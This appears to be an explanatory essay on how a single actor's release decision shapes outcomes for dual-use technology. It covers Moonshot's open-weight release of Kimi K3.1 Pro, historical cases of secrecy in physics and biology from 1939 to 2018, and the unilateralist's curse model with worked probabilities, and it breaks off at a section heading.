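# How one actor's release decisions shape outcomes in dual-use technology

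## What a release decision is, and when one actor can make it for everyone

A release decision is a developer's or researcher's choice about who may use a new technology and on what terms. The choice is hardest for dual-use technology, which is knowledge or tools that serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, such as nuclear physics, the genetics of dangerous viruses, or software that finds security flaws. Often several groups have the same technology at about the same time, and any of them can publish it without asking the rest. The group most willing to publish then decides for the others and for everyone the technology affects. Economists began to analyse problems with this structure in the 1980s, philosophers turned to the case of publication in the 2010s, and AI developers now face the problem every few months.

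In the autumn of 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI offered their strongest models only over the internet, through servers they controlled. On 23 October, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of similar strength. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents on programming work, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For twelve days, people could use Kimi K3.1 Pro only through Moonshot. Then, on 4 November, Moonshot put the model itself on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Using a common index of model ability, Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic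 had released 64 days earlier. Anthropic still kept Fable 5.1 on servers it controlled, but anyone could now download a model with about the same general ability.

### Weights, open weights and hosted access

Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that essentially make up a language model. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which training turns a little at a time until the model predicts text well. The weights contain most of what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

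A model has open weights when its developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. With hosted access, people use a model through its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, reviewed sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition requires. The missing data hinders scientists who want to reproduce a model much more than people who want to misuse it, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and to fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change how it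 behaves.

Hacking skill can be used both to attack systems and to secure them. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI models evaluated Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a simulated company network with no active defenders. A full attack required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A company could use the same ability to find the holes in its own systems first. Moonshot argues for open weights on this basis, saying they let more organisations inspect and secure their software, including old systems that get little attention, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported.

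### From internal use to full openness

A developer can choose among several options between keeping a model private and publishing everything. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges them in six levels, using examples from 2018 to 2022. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, whose business depends on shared models, but the paper covers the drawbacks of openness as well as its benefits.

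| Level | What outsiders get | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few outputs that the developer picks | Complete |
| Staged release | Access in steps, by model size, user group or date, with a review between steps | The option to stop before the next step |
| Hosted | An app or web page that takes requests and returns answers | Filters, monitoring, and the power to cut off a user or withdraw the model |
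| Cloud or API | A programming interface, sometimes with fine-tuning | The same powers, and limits on the rate of requests |
| Downloadable | The weights, sometimes only for approved applicants | Licence terms, and a say in who gets the first copies |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | Licence terms at most |

The term "hosted access" covers both the hosted and API rows, where the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Solaiman describes the whole range as a gradient, along which outside research and auditing get easier as control gets harder. But the developer's ability to reverse its decision drops sharply between API access and download, because it can revoke an API key but can't make a stranger delete a file. Approving applicants one by one does not restore much control, since researchers pass copies to colleagues. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. *Beyond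 the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence forbade.

Staged release moves a model through the other release levels in sequence, and its value depends on the review between steps. When Moonshot opened its hosted service, it promised in the same announcement to release the weights by 4 November, and it released them twelve days later. Setting the date in advance leaves little room for lessons from the first step to change the second.

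Publishing a model also does not mean that everyone can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, which is whether a developer has released something, from access, which is whether people can use it. Access depends on resources, technical usability and whether the released parts serve the user's purpose. By the paper's figures, Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, even with its parameters stored at reduced precision. K3.1 Pro has roughly seven times as many parameters, so at the same precision its weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes. Holding them would require twenty of Nvidia's larger H200 processors, which comes to $640,000 at the paper's prices, excluding servers.

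Few individuals can pay that, but they can rent processors by the hour or use the model through a company that hosts open-weight models. A free chat app may reach more people, including unskilled attackers, than the weights alone do. A host can block the account of someone who misuses the model, but a group that runs it on its own machines works unobserved. High hardware costs therefore reduce the number of people who can escape all oversight, though they restrict well-funded groups the least.

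### Best shots and weakest links

Economists classify collective problems by how individual efforts combine. Often the efforts add up, as when many households each save a little water. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other cases. In a best-shot problem, the largest single effort determines the outcome. If ten laboratories look for a vaccine, the public needs only one to succeed. In a weakest-link problem, the smallest effort determines the outcome. If each landowner on an island maintains one stretch of the sea dike, the water comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the rest is.

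Secrecy is a weakest-link good because it lasts only while every holder maintains it. If nineteen laboratories withhold a result and a twentieth posts it online, the nineteen have only delayed its release. Publication is a best-shot good because one posting makes the result available to every reader. People who want a technology withheld therefore have to persuade every holder, while people who want it public need only one willing holder.

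Theory predicts that people shirk least in weakest-link problems, where any one person's failure makes the whole effort fail, and most in best-shot problems, where each can wait for somebody else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this with players who moved in turn in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed it. The finding is only partly reassuring for secrecy, because players in a public-goods experiment all gain from the good, whereas holders of a dual-use technology may disagree about whether secrecy is a good at all. A holder who thinks publication would help the world has no reason to keep the technology secret.

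If publication required every holder's consent, the most cautious holder would instead decide for everyone, much as one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that the other fourteen members support. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) treats such vetoes as the same problem in reverse. A rule of unanimous consent would therefore lead to too few releases rather than too many.

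### Four conditions

One actor decides for everyone when four things hold together:

- several actors are able to release the technology;
- the effects fall on others;
- nobody can easily reverse the release;
- no earlier substitute exists, a substitute being another source of about the same capability.

Bostrom and colleagues consider actors who can each act alone in a way that significantly affects the others, and they add that the problem is worse when the action is irreversible. Whether substitutes exist matters especially for AI, where comparable models tend to appear within months of each other. If any one of the conditions fails, the problem becomes smaller but seldom disappears.

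When several actors can each release a technology, the outcome depends on whichever of them judges release most favourably, and the chance that one of them is badly mistaken grows with the size of the group. A sole holder can still make a terrible decision, but it will rest on that holder's ordinary judgement. The group of capable AI developers is not small. In mid-October 2026, Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two new American releases, more than twenty open-weight models from Chinese companies would have ranked above the best Western one, though one company can account for several of those models. There were fewer developers at the very top, where the four highest-ranked models on the index that Mozilla used in September were all closed.

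Other holders would have little to object to if the releaser alone bore the consequences, as when a restaurant publishes its secret recipe and risks its own business. But releasing a model that can write working attacks puts hospitals, banks and anyone with unpatched software at risk, and none of them took part in the decision. The benefits of a release also spread to people who had no part in it, so it is too simple to treat every release as a harm that one party inflicts on the rest.

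A developer that regrets opening a hosted service can close it. Bostrom and colleagues think a milder problem remains even then, because harm may occur before anyone notices the mistake, and undoing it costs money. Their example of an irreversible action is that of Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859 to hunt. Many other landowners could have done the same but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, because copies remain on machines the developer cannot reach.

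The hardest condition to judge is the absence of a substitute, and Moonshot based much of its case for releasing K3.1 Pro on it. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It removed security-related material from the training data, then tested whether the model could turn recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. On this in-house test, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds from Moonshot's figures that the older K3 solved 33.3% and V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, solved 85.7%. Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier (2026), in *Kimi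 K3.1 Pro*, calls this point serious but impossible for outsiders to check.

The closed models are a poor substitute because their developers filter requests and can cut users off, which makes them less useful to an attacker than their raw scores suggest. DeepSeek's model is a much closer match, and if Moonshot's numbers are right, it weakens the charge that K3.1 Pro gave attackers something new. But developers can cite each open release as the substitute that excuses the next, and steps that each look small can add up to a large increase in capability. Moonshot's own open models went from 33.3% to 81.0% on the test in little more than three months.

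A later substitute still limits one actor's influence, because that actor then decides only when the technology becomes available, not whether it does. Raschka's comparison gives a rough idea of the delay. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model when it came out on 1 December, scored somewhat below K3.1 Pro and matched a level that closed models had reached 175 days before. If Moonshot had withheld its model, another developer would probably have published an equal one eventually, and Moonshot's decision to release would then have made such a model available months sooner.

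### Three reasons to release when others hold back

An actor that publishes alone may expect different consequences from the others, may tolerate more risk, or may stand to gain privately. Different expectations can be enough by themselves. Suppose a release brings society a benefit of 10 if all goes well and a loss of 100 if it goes badly. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 5% expects a net gain of 4.5, while one that puts it at 15% expects a net loss of 6.5. Both want what is best for society and would publish if they expected any net gain, but only the first developer does. Bostrom and colleagues concentrate on this situation, and their central point is that honest error is enough to cause too many releases, even when nobody is selfish or reckless.

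Now suppose both developers agree on 5%. One still publishes at any expected gain, while the other requires an expected gain of at least 10 because publishing cannot be undone. They differ in risk tolerance, which is how favourable an actor's estimate must be before it releases. The more tolerant actor has the lower threshold. Finally, suppose a developer accepts the more pessimistic figure and expects society to lose 6.5, but expects to earn 8 for itself.

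Releasing open weights can benefit a company commercially. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a company short of computing capacity use hardware that other firms have already paid for, while it continues to sell its own subscriptions. Withholding weights also benefits some companies. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a world dominated by open-weight models as "a dystopian hellscape", and OpenAI would also find it harder to charge for access in that world.

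The reasons call for different responses. New evidence can change an estimate, and an agreed standard of caution can bring thresholds closer together, but neither does much to deter a developer that profits from a release it expects to be harmful. Outsiders can seldom tell which reason applies. Moonshot gave up 9.5 points on its own exploit test, which suggests that it gave some weight to the consequences, but legal risk would also explain that choice. AsiaOne noted that about a week before the announcement, China had proposed a ban on exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrictions on tools that find vulnerabilities. The proposal is very unlikely to have prompted the cuts, since training a model of this size takes longer than a week, but a Beijing company may well have anticipated it.

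## 1939 to 2018: physicists and biologists try to withhold dangerous results

Physicists and biologists argued over publishing dangerous results several times between 1939 and 2018. The record usually shows who could have published, who objected and what the deciding party believed. It also gives some idea of how soon someone else would have published the same result. Motives are easier to establish once the people involved have let historians read their letters.

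### The neutron results of 1939

In January 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, which could be used in a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee from the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

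By 1939 Szilard was doing experiments at Columbia University in New York as a guest, on borrowed money, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also investigating whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if it did. He also told Joliot-Curie to expect a cable if his colleagues agreed on any steps. Two days later Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist, wrote to Paris about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

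The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard then pressed for secrecy. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal to wait. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. Szilard's circle also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper, so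 the plan now needed only the agreement of the French.

Joliot-Curie replied in early April that his opinion was "to publish now". Weart found several reasons in the French group's later testimony. Like Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, the French thought a bomb was many years away, and they expected nuclear power much sooner. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy in principle. The group doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics community. They also feared losing money for their energy research if others published first, and they expected privately circulated manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

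An American news agency reinforced these doubts by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already announced the French result. Joliot-Curie believed the report. Szilard corrected the mistake by cable, but the French still refused, which suggests that their other reasons were enough.

Columbia then released its papers. On 22 April, *Nature* printed a second French paper, which estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. Columbia's estimate of two had made a chain reaction look barely possible, but the French overestimate convinced many physicists that the danger was real. In Germany, three scientists wrote to government ministries about it, and in Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. The paper therefore led to official research in at least two countries that were soon at war.

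Somebody else would probably have published before long, since fission was public knowledge and several laboratories had the skill to study it. But Weart found that only Columbia was running a similar experiment at the time, and Columbia was willing to wait. If the French had agreed to wait too, publication might have been delayed by some months, which could have mattered a lot in 1939.

### How American physicists censored themselves in 1940

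Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but those in neutral America continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940. He asked the government committee on uranium to organise secrecy, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

That spring, Fermi and a student measured how carbon behaves in a reactor and found it suitable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi to withhold it. German scientists later made their own measurement, got it wrong, and turned to a much scarcer material that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Of all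 these cases, this one offers the strongest evidence that withholding a result did some good, though the benefit also depended on a German mistake that nobody in New York could have counted on.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a result that pointed towards plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, chaired a small National Academy of Sciences committee on uranium papers. He asked journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee would let harmless ones through and circulate sensitive ones among a limited number of researchers. It would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the plan covered all American fission research. The official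 history of the bomb project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary and praises the scientists' complete cooperation.

Szilard had offered much the same terms the year before, including protection for authors' claims to a discovery. By June 1940, though, German troops were defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit also needed the consent of only American editors, because the war had already stopped the French from publishing.

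### The hydrogen bomb article of 1979

The mechanism of the hydrogen bomb was a secret for decades. Bostrom and colleagues write that only four governments are thought to have known it in the late 1970s, and that each had chosen not to reveal it. Howard Morland, writing for the American magazine *The Progressive*, pieced together an account of it. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small security elite. They accepted that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa, but judged that undermining secrecy would do more good.

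The US government went to court, and on 9 March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred *The Progressive* from publishing any restricted data in its article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). Later that month he extended the ban with a preliminary injunction. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, Warren reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He also found no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details.

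The injunction bound only the magazine. Newspapers published the information, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources, although the government maintained that the article revealed restricted data. If he was right, anyone with enough patience could have assembled the same account, so the four governments had never been the only ones able to release it.

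The harm the article could do also depended on who could use it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that only large, state-like organisations can build nuclear weapons, even with perfect knowledge. Easily rediscovered facts are relatively safe to share when the likely misusers are few and sophisticated enough to find them unaided, but more dangerous when many unskilled people could act on them. By this reasoning the bomb article was less dangerous than its subject suggests, though a government starting a weapons programme might still have saved time by reading it.

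### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) dates biologists' awareness of dual use to the 1970s, when they learned to make recombinant DNA by combining genes from different organisms. Some feared that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until scientists could assess the hazards at an international meeting.

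Any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory could have ignored the request, and some scientists objected that the hazards were speculative and the medical promise large. But by Berg's later account, everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk, but that the most dangerous kinds should remain on hold. The National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines in 1976 that its grant holders had to follow. It relaxed them over the following years as experience reduced the original fears.

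The moratorium held, but it required less than Szilard had asked for. Researchers held off on some experiments for about seven months and did not have to keep any finished discovery secret. The organisers also focused on accidents and largely left deliberate misuse aside. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that scientists will accept a pause in research than that they will keep a result secret.

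### Mousepox, poliovirus and the journals' statement of 2003

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published a paper on an altered mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Critics feared that somebody could use the finding to make smallpox resistant to vaccines. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change without realising the danger. Lewis and colleagues report that some experts also said the paper helped defenders by prompting work on smallpox drugs. A second group at the same institution thought the result was predictable and said the researchers should not have attempted the work. If the result was predictable, other scientists could have foreseen it too, and withholding the paper would have given less protection than its critics hoped.

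The following year, a team at Stony Brook in New York announced that it had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Its leader, Eckard Wimmer, said the aim was to prove it could be done, and the team presented the work as a warning. Some members of Congress criticised the journal *Science* for printing it. Natural poliovirus still circulated in several countries, so synthesis was not the only way to obtain it, but the demonstration also applied to viruses that were much harder to get.

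In February 2003 a group of journal editors and scientists responded with a joint statement. They said that editors might sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits, and should then ask for changes or decline to publish. They encouraged each journal to screen papers but set up no common body like Breit's committee to decide for all of them. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* records that when researchers published their reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, they added a late note explaining the purpose of the work.

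### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 bird flu has killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it does not spread reliably between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that he had made a version that spread among laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar conclusion by another method. Each had a paper ready, so either could have made the central finding public on his own.

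The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended in December that the journals omit the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year. Supporters of publication said that health officials needed to know which genetic changes to look for in wild birds. Opponents said that the researchers had created a danger in order to study it, and that the full papers would make an attacker's work much easier.

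In March the board changed its position after examining revised manuscripts and further evidence. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six, and both appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had also tried to control Fouchier's paper through its export rules. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind, and it lifted the pause in 2017 after writing new review rules.

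Both virologists waited while governments, the World Health Organization and other scientists argued, so neither decided for everyone. The delay also had a drawback. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late, public fight over a paper draws attention to it and reveals to bad actors which approaches experts consider most dangerous. Fouchier had described his result to a hall full of people before the board first ruled.

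Too much caution can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralize, but they withheld its genetic sequence. Few other groups could then work on a treatment. When other laboratories finally received samples, their tests contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins failed.

### Horsepox

In 2016 the virologist David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta in Canada built horsepox, a virus harmless to people, from pieces of DNA they bought by mail order. Horsepox is closely related to smallpox, which health workers eradicated in the 1970s and which officially remains in only two guarded laboratories. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018, as Lentzos recounts in *How do we control dangerous biological research?* (2018). Scientists and health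 experts had written to the publisher to object, but the publisher's review committee found that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that the paper describing how a team made horsepox virus gave useful help to anyone trying to recreate smallpox. He adds that the team could have studied horsepox as a vaccine without publishing how it made the virus. He responds to the argument that the work usefully showed what was possible by saying that the same reasoning could justify many dangerous experiments, each creating a new risk to prove that the risk exists.

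Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, reply that talented scientists can use what is already in print without a blueprint. They say four Canadian federal agencies evaluated their horsepox synthesis paper at their request. They argue that governments should control possession of dangerous viruses, since attempts to oppose technological advances have failed for centuries. But they also say the work demanded advanced training and insider knowledge. The harder the work was, the more a published account could help somebody repeat it. A synthetic biologist on a World Health Organization smallpox committee said the synthesis paper contained things he would not have known how to do.

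In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, which philosophers had formally modelled two years earlier. He imagined 100 scientists who each decide in good faith whether making horsepox would benefit humanity. The virus remains unmade only if all 100 decide against making it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic scientist. Lentzos used Lewis's argument to criticise American policy, which left such decisions mainly to individual researchers.

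The horsepox case fits this structure better than the assumption of good faith. The pharmaceutical company Tonix paid for the work and hoped to sell a vaccine. The team wrote in its paper that the only known natural sample was unavailable. WGBH's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) reports that Evans later gave a commercial reason, which was that old restrictions on the sample might have hampered sales. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has said it would have shared its sample, though Lentzos adds that it would not allow commercial use. Evans may well have believed that the work was good for the world, but 99 impartial colleagues would not have had his sponsor's commercial reason to go ahead.

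Others would probably have synthesized horsepox eventually. In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* (2017), DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall regard the experiment as demonstrating abilities that scientists already assumed they had. Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had made another relative of smallpox, and Koblentz observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020) that almost nobody reacted.

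### What made restraint work

The table compares the cases on four factors that might explain success: few actors, a shared forum, a chokepoint and a short delay. A chokepoint is a body, such as a journal or funder, whose approval researchers need before they can publish or even start work.

| Case | Who could act | Shared forum | Chokepoint | Delay requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
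| Neutrons, 1939 | Two groups | Letters and cables | Journals, if authors agreed | Indefinite | Published within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | Many US laboratories | Academy committee | US journals | Indefinite, with later publication promised | Withheld |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Many laboratories | Academy committee, then Asilomar | Funders | Until the conference | Paused, then resumed under rules |
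| Hydrogen bomb, 1979 | Four governments and any able outsider | None | Court order against one magazine | Indefinite | Published after eight months |
| Mousepox and poliovirus, 2001–02 | One team each | None | Individual journals | None | Published |
| H5N1, 2011–12 | Two teams | Advisory board and international meetings | Journals and funders | 60 days for research | Published after some months |
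| Horsepox, 2018 | One team | None before the work | Individual journals | None | Published after two rejections |

Most cases on the list are failures, partly because successful secrecy leaves few traces. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who quietly destroyed virus stocks after an alarming result. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible and at first decided to tell nobody. They write that he told his colleagues only after war broke out, and that this set off the British bomb project.

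The number of actors explains little about whether they can agree on restraint. Two groups could not agree in 1939, while dozens of laboratories kept to the 1974 moratorium. A smaller group has fewer people who might misjudge, but that doesn't help when one member firmly favours publication.

Working through a respected forum seems to have mattered more. Breit and Berg both worked through the National Academy of Sciences, while Szilard's letter to Paris was a personal appeal. Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more believable if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a prominent American physicist. But a forum can also decide in favour of release. The H5N1 papers received more official discussion than any of the others, and journals published them in full.

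Researchers accept short delays more easily, especially when something useful will happen in the meantime. The biologists of 1974 knew that a conference was coming, and AI developers later did something similar when they released language models in stages. A short limit isn't essential, since Breit succeeded with an open-ended delay, but his promise of eventual credit meant that authors lost less by waiting.

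The best explanation for these results is that restraint worked where a chokepoint covered every route. American physicists in 1940 had few other places to publish, and most American biologists in the 1970s depended on public grants. By contrast, the 1979 court controlled only one magazine among many, the horsepox paper needed only one willing journal, and the 1939 plan had no way to stop an author who refused to wait. Both successful chokepoints also depended on consent, since editors joined Breit's plan voluntarily and the biologists stopped work before any funder required it. The war may explain the success in 1940 as much as the committee's design does.

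Inglesby concludes that review should come before an experiment starts or receives funding, because by the time a paper reaches a journal, many people have already read it. Such a rule would also have to cover privately funded research and foreign laboratories. The American policy in force when Evans began covered only listed pathogens and research with US government funding. Horsepox was not on the list, and a company had paid for the work.

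## 2012 to 2016: the unilateralist's curse and the principle of conformity

The argument about 100 well-meaning scientists, which Lewis applied to horsepox, comes from the Oxford researchers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. Their colleague Stuart Armstrong worked out part of the game theory in a 2012 technical report. The working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) then set out the whole argument, and the journal *Social Epistemology* published a revised version in January 2016. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful initiative to go ahead too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can start it.

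Sah and Stiglitz (1985) had already studied a similar problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, which compared two ways of organising decision-makers who sometimes misjudge a project. In a "polyarchy", either of two firms can take the project on. In a "hierarchy", two bureaus must both approve it. If each decision-maker accepts a given project with probability p, the project goes ahead with probability p(2 − p) in the polyarchy and p² in the hierarchy. The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Which system does better depends on how many projects are good and on which mistake is worse. Sah and Stiglitz had market and bureaucratic economies in mind, whereas Bostrom and colleagues asked what happens when the project affects everybody and all the decision-makers want what is best for the world.

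### The model

Suppose an initiative, such as publishing a dangerous result, has a true value V for the world, which is positive if the initiative does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm. Nobody knows V. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V plus an error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so one unit of value is the size of a typical error.

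Now let V be −1, so the initiative is harmful. An actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. It holds back with a probability of 0.841. All N actors hold back with a probability of 0.841 multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − 0.841^N.

| Number of actors | Chance that someone goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
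| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Each actor is right 84% of the time, but in a group of ten, at least one will probably do the harmful thing. As the number of actors grows, the probability of this approaches 1, unless errors are always too small to make the initiative look good.

The same rule works almost perfectly for beneficial initiatives. If V is +1, the initiative goes ahead unless all five actors are too pessimistic, which has about a one in 10,000 chance of happening. This asymmetry biases the group towards action, although none of its members is biased.

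The curse also depends on the size of the harm. With V at −3, the chance that at least one of ten actors goes ahead is only about 1%, because an error of three standard deviations is rare. The curse is therefore worst when the harm is small compared with the uncertainty about it. Even a large harm can meet this condition, because estimates of what people will do with a new technology can be wrong by a lot.

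### The highest estimate and the average estimate

Bostrom and colleagues named the unilateralist's curse after the winner's curse in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field, each estimates how much oil the field holds, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win. But the highest of several estimates is usually too high, so the winner often pays more than the field is worth. A unilateralist is in a similar position to the winning bidder, except that its mistake affects others as well.

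With errors like those in the model, the highest of two estimates exceeds the truth by 0.56 on average, the highest of five by 1.16 and the highest of ten by 1.54. The average of the estimates becomes more accurate as actors are added, with a typical error of 0.45 for five and 0.32 for ten. Ten people are therefore a better guide than any one of them if somebody averages their estimates, but worse if the person with the highest estimate decides.

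In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each member of a jury is right more than half the time, and they err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes theorems of this kind as the technical core of the argument that democracies make good decisions because they draw on many minds. Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of Condorcet's theorem.

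### Unequal risk tolerance

Bostrom and colleagues give every actor in a group the same threshold. Real actors differ in risk tolerance, and the formula extends easily to that case, although the following figures are not from their paper.

Suppose five cautious actors each release only if their estimate of V is above 1. If V is −1, each releases only when its error is greater than 2, which happens 2.3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five releases is 11%. Suppose one of them is then replaced by a tolerant actor that releases on any estimate above −1, while the other four keep their threshold. The tolerant actor releases whenever its error is positive, which is half the time, so the chance that at least one of the five releases rises to 54%.

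It would take about thirty of the cautious actors to create as much risk as the tolerant one creates alone. Counting the actors who can release a technology can therefore mislead, because one actor with a low threshold can matter more than dozens with high ones. Making the four cautious actors more cautious would barely reduce the risk, which would fall only from 54% to 50% even if they never released at all.

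An actor with poor judgement has a similar effect to a tolerant one. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay for people who campaign for the welfare of AI systems, adds that unreliable actors act alone more often and may also carry out the initiative badly. The essay also considers initiatives that need two willing actors instead of one. In the model, with V at −1 and ten actors, this requirement lowers the risk from 82% to 49%, but a small group of optimists can still decide for everybody.

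### Shared errors

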